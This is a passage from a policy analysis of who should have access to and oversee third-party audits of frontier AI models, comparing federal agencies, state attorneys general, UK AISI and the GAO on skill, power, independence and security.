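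The third phase could also reveal whether developers choose lenient IVOs. With five developers and ARI's five areas of risk, each round would have 25 pairs of examinations. If choice made no difference, the developer's IVO would be the more favourable one in about half the pairs, and the chance of it being more favourable in 18 or more would be only about 2%. This assumes that the pairs are independent and that one report in each pair is clearly more favourable, so a real comparison would be messier. But the comparison would show a pattern that inspectors might miss by reading one report at a time.

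Critics usually object that government is too slow. ARI thinks the government can maintain enough expertise, but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously as the industry grows. ARI suggests borrowing a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules, which would help with Kratsios's concern about salaries.

Another objection is that putting so much power in the executive branch invites political interference. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), gives the June order against Anthropic's model as an example. But Sexton points out that IVOs wouldn't remove this risk, because under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to restrict a model.

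ARI's main safeguard is the courts. An emergency order against a developer would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This would protect a developer if an official exaggerated a bad report, but it would not protect the public if an official ignored one. The GAO would review the system before it expired after nine years, so it could take years to discover that examiners had been too lenient.

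#### Which audits should the government do itself?

Stein and colleagues divide auditing between public and private bodies by type of test. In the nine industries they studied, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when the risks to outsiders were high or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, for example, public bodies are heavily involved from designing the audit to judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

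Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in critical-risk tests that require deep access to a model. Under public supervision, private auditors could do most governance and security audits, as well as tests that need only ordinary access. In the invented example, a private auditor could test the model with the weapons filter in place, while government staff helped test it with the filter removed.

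Testing by government staff would partly settle the dispute over handing over sensitive findings, since those staff would have helped to produce many of the most dangerous ones. It wouldn't reduce the risk of theft, and it would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. Their case studies also don't measure effectiveness, so they don't prove that public testing produces better audits.

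### What state officials could realistically judge

State officials could make good use of a full report even if they couldn't test a model themselves. In the weapons-filter example, a lawyer with no technical training could notice who wrote most of the requests and how short the testing was. The lawyer would need an expert to judge whether the auditor's own requests were realistic, and a technical team to repeat the test.

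Illinois's access rules are almost backwards. Its officials probably couldn't do much with a model snapshot, but they could read a full report and ask the auditor sensible questions. Instead they get the redacted version, which may omit exactly the facts a non-specialist could understand.

In California, the Government Operations Agency will register auditors, while the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of safety incidents under SB 53. An incident is one of the best reasons to examine an auditor's file, but the agency that can investigate the auditor might hear about it late unless the two offices share information quickly.

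States can hire some experts, but they compete with developers for them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists one contributor who has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and two who have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. The report also says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. State attorneys general often investigate companies together, so several states could share one technical team instead of each building its own.

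A state attorney general can also sue and doesn't answer to the president. That independence would be useful if a federal official ignored a damaging report to protect a friendly developer. But attorneys general in Illinois and California are elected, and one who was running for governor might be tempted to make a minor finding sound frightening. States could share one reading room as well as one team to limit the number of copies of the reports.

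### Can governments rely on each other's inspections?

A developer with customers in 30 countries can't easily host 30 teams of inspectors. Brundage and colleagues hope that several governments could accept the same auditing standards, with some variation between jurisdictions. An inspection by one government might then spare the others most of the work.

Governments could probably share facts about an audit more easily than verdicts on whether it was adequate. Suppose British inspectors established that an auditor had sent 80 requests, reported 50, and tested the same filter that customers use. Those facts would be equally useful to regulators in Brussels and Illinois. Each government would still have to decide whether the audit was adequate, because that depends on local law. Sharing the facts would also disclose less sensitive information than sending every government the full report.

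Britain would be a natural partner for the United States. UK AISI has about six to eight times CAISI's funding, depending on the source, and Transformer reports it has more than three times the staff. The two institutes already have an agreement to share research and model testing. OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in models they released in 2026, but listed none that CAISI had found. However, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and most frontier developers are American. For now, the institute could inspect an American auditor's file only if the auditor and developer agreed.

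Financial auditing suggests that governments accept foreign inspections only when they trust the inspectors. The United States insisted on seeing Chinese auditors' working papers for itself. Questioning people abroad is awkward even with legal authority. In November 2026, three accountants based in Southeast Asia sued the PCAOB for requiring them to fly to Washington at their own expense (Perera, 2026, *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*).

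An American inspector might be less willing than a foreign one to criticise an important American company. But a foreign government with its own AI industry might want to hurt a rival company or learn its methods. Joint inspections would reduce both problems, since each team could see what the other asked for and what it left out. Export controls and classification rules would still keep foreign inspectors from seeing parts of the unredacted report.

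### Giving two bodies access

The candidates have different weaknesses, so there is a good case for giving more than one of them access.

| Candidate | Skill | Power | Independence | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB-style non-profit | Potentially high, because it could pay well | Could punish auditors, but would need an agency to act against developers | Depends on who controls appointments and money | Would have to build its own systems |
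| Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act | Uncertain, without a budget or hiring authority | High: files, licences and repeat assessments | Weak protection from the administration | Could use existing federal systems, though hackers have broken into some |
| CAISI | Good, but with few staff | Very little | Weak at present | Could use federal systems, with easier access to classified information than a private body |
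| State agencies and attorneys general | Mostly legal | Illinois can sue developers, and California can strike off auditors | Separate from the federal government, but open to state politics | Each state that holds a copy adds a target |
| UK AISI | High | No regulatory powers | Separate from American politics | Would involve moving secrets across borders |

Suppose, as an invented example, that each body has a 40% chance of overlooking or burying a serious failing and a 2% chance each year of having its copy stolen. If the bodies act independently, adding a second cuts the chance that they all miss or bury the failing from 40% to 16%, and adding a third cuts it to about 6%. The yearly chance of at least one theft rises to about 4% with two copies and 6% with three. A second body looks worthwhile unless a theft would do far more harm than a missed failing, but the case for a third is weaker.

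The assumption most likely to fail is that the officials with access are independent of each other. The FRONTIER Act would let both the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General obtain an IVO's full report, but they serve the same president. If the White House wanted to ignore a report, both officials might do so. Giving access to a state attorney general or the GAO would therefore add more protection than giving it to a second official in the same administration.

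The GAO may be the easier of the two to add, because it works for Congress and already has a broad legal right to see federal agencies' records. It couldn't punish an auditor, but it could tell Congress that the Under Secretary had received a damning report and done nothing. Its staff could read the reports in the Under Secretary's secure room, so no second copy would be needed.
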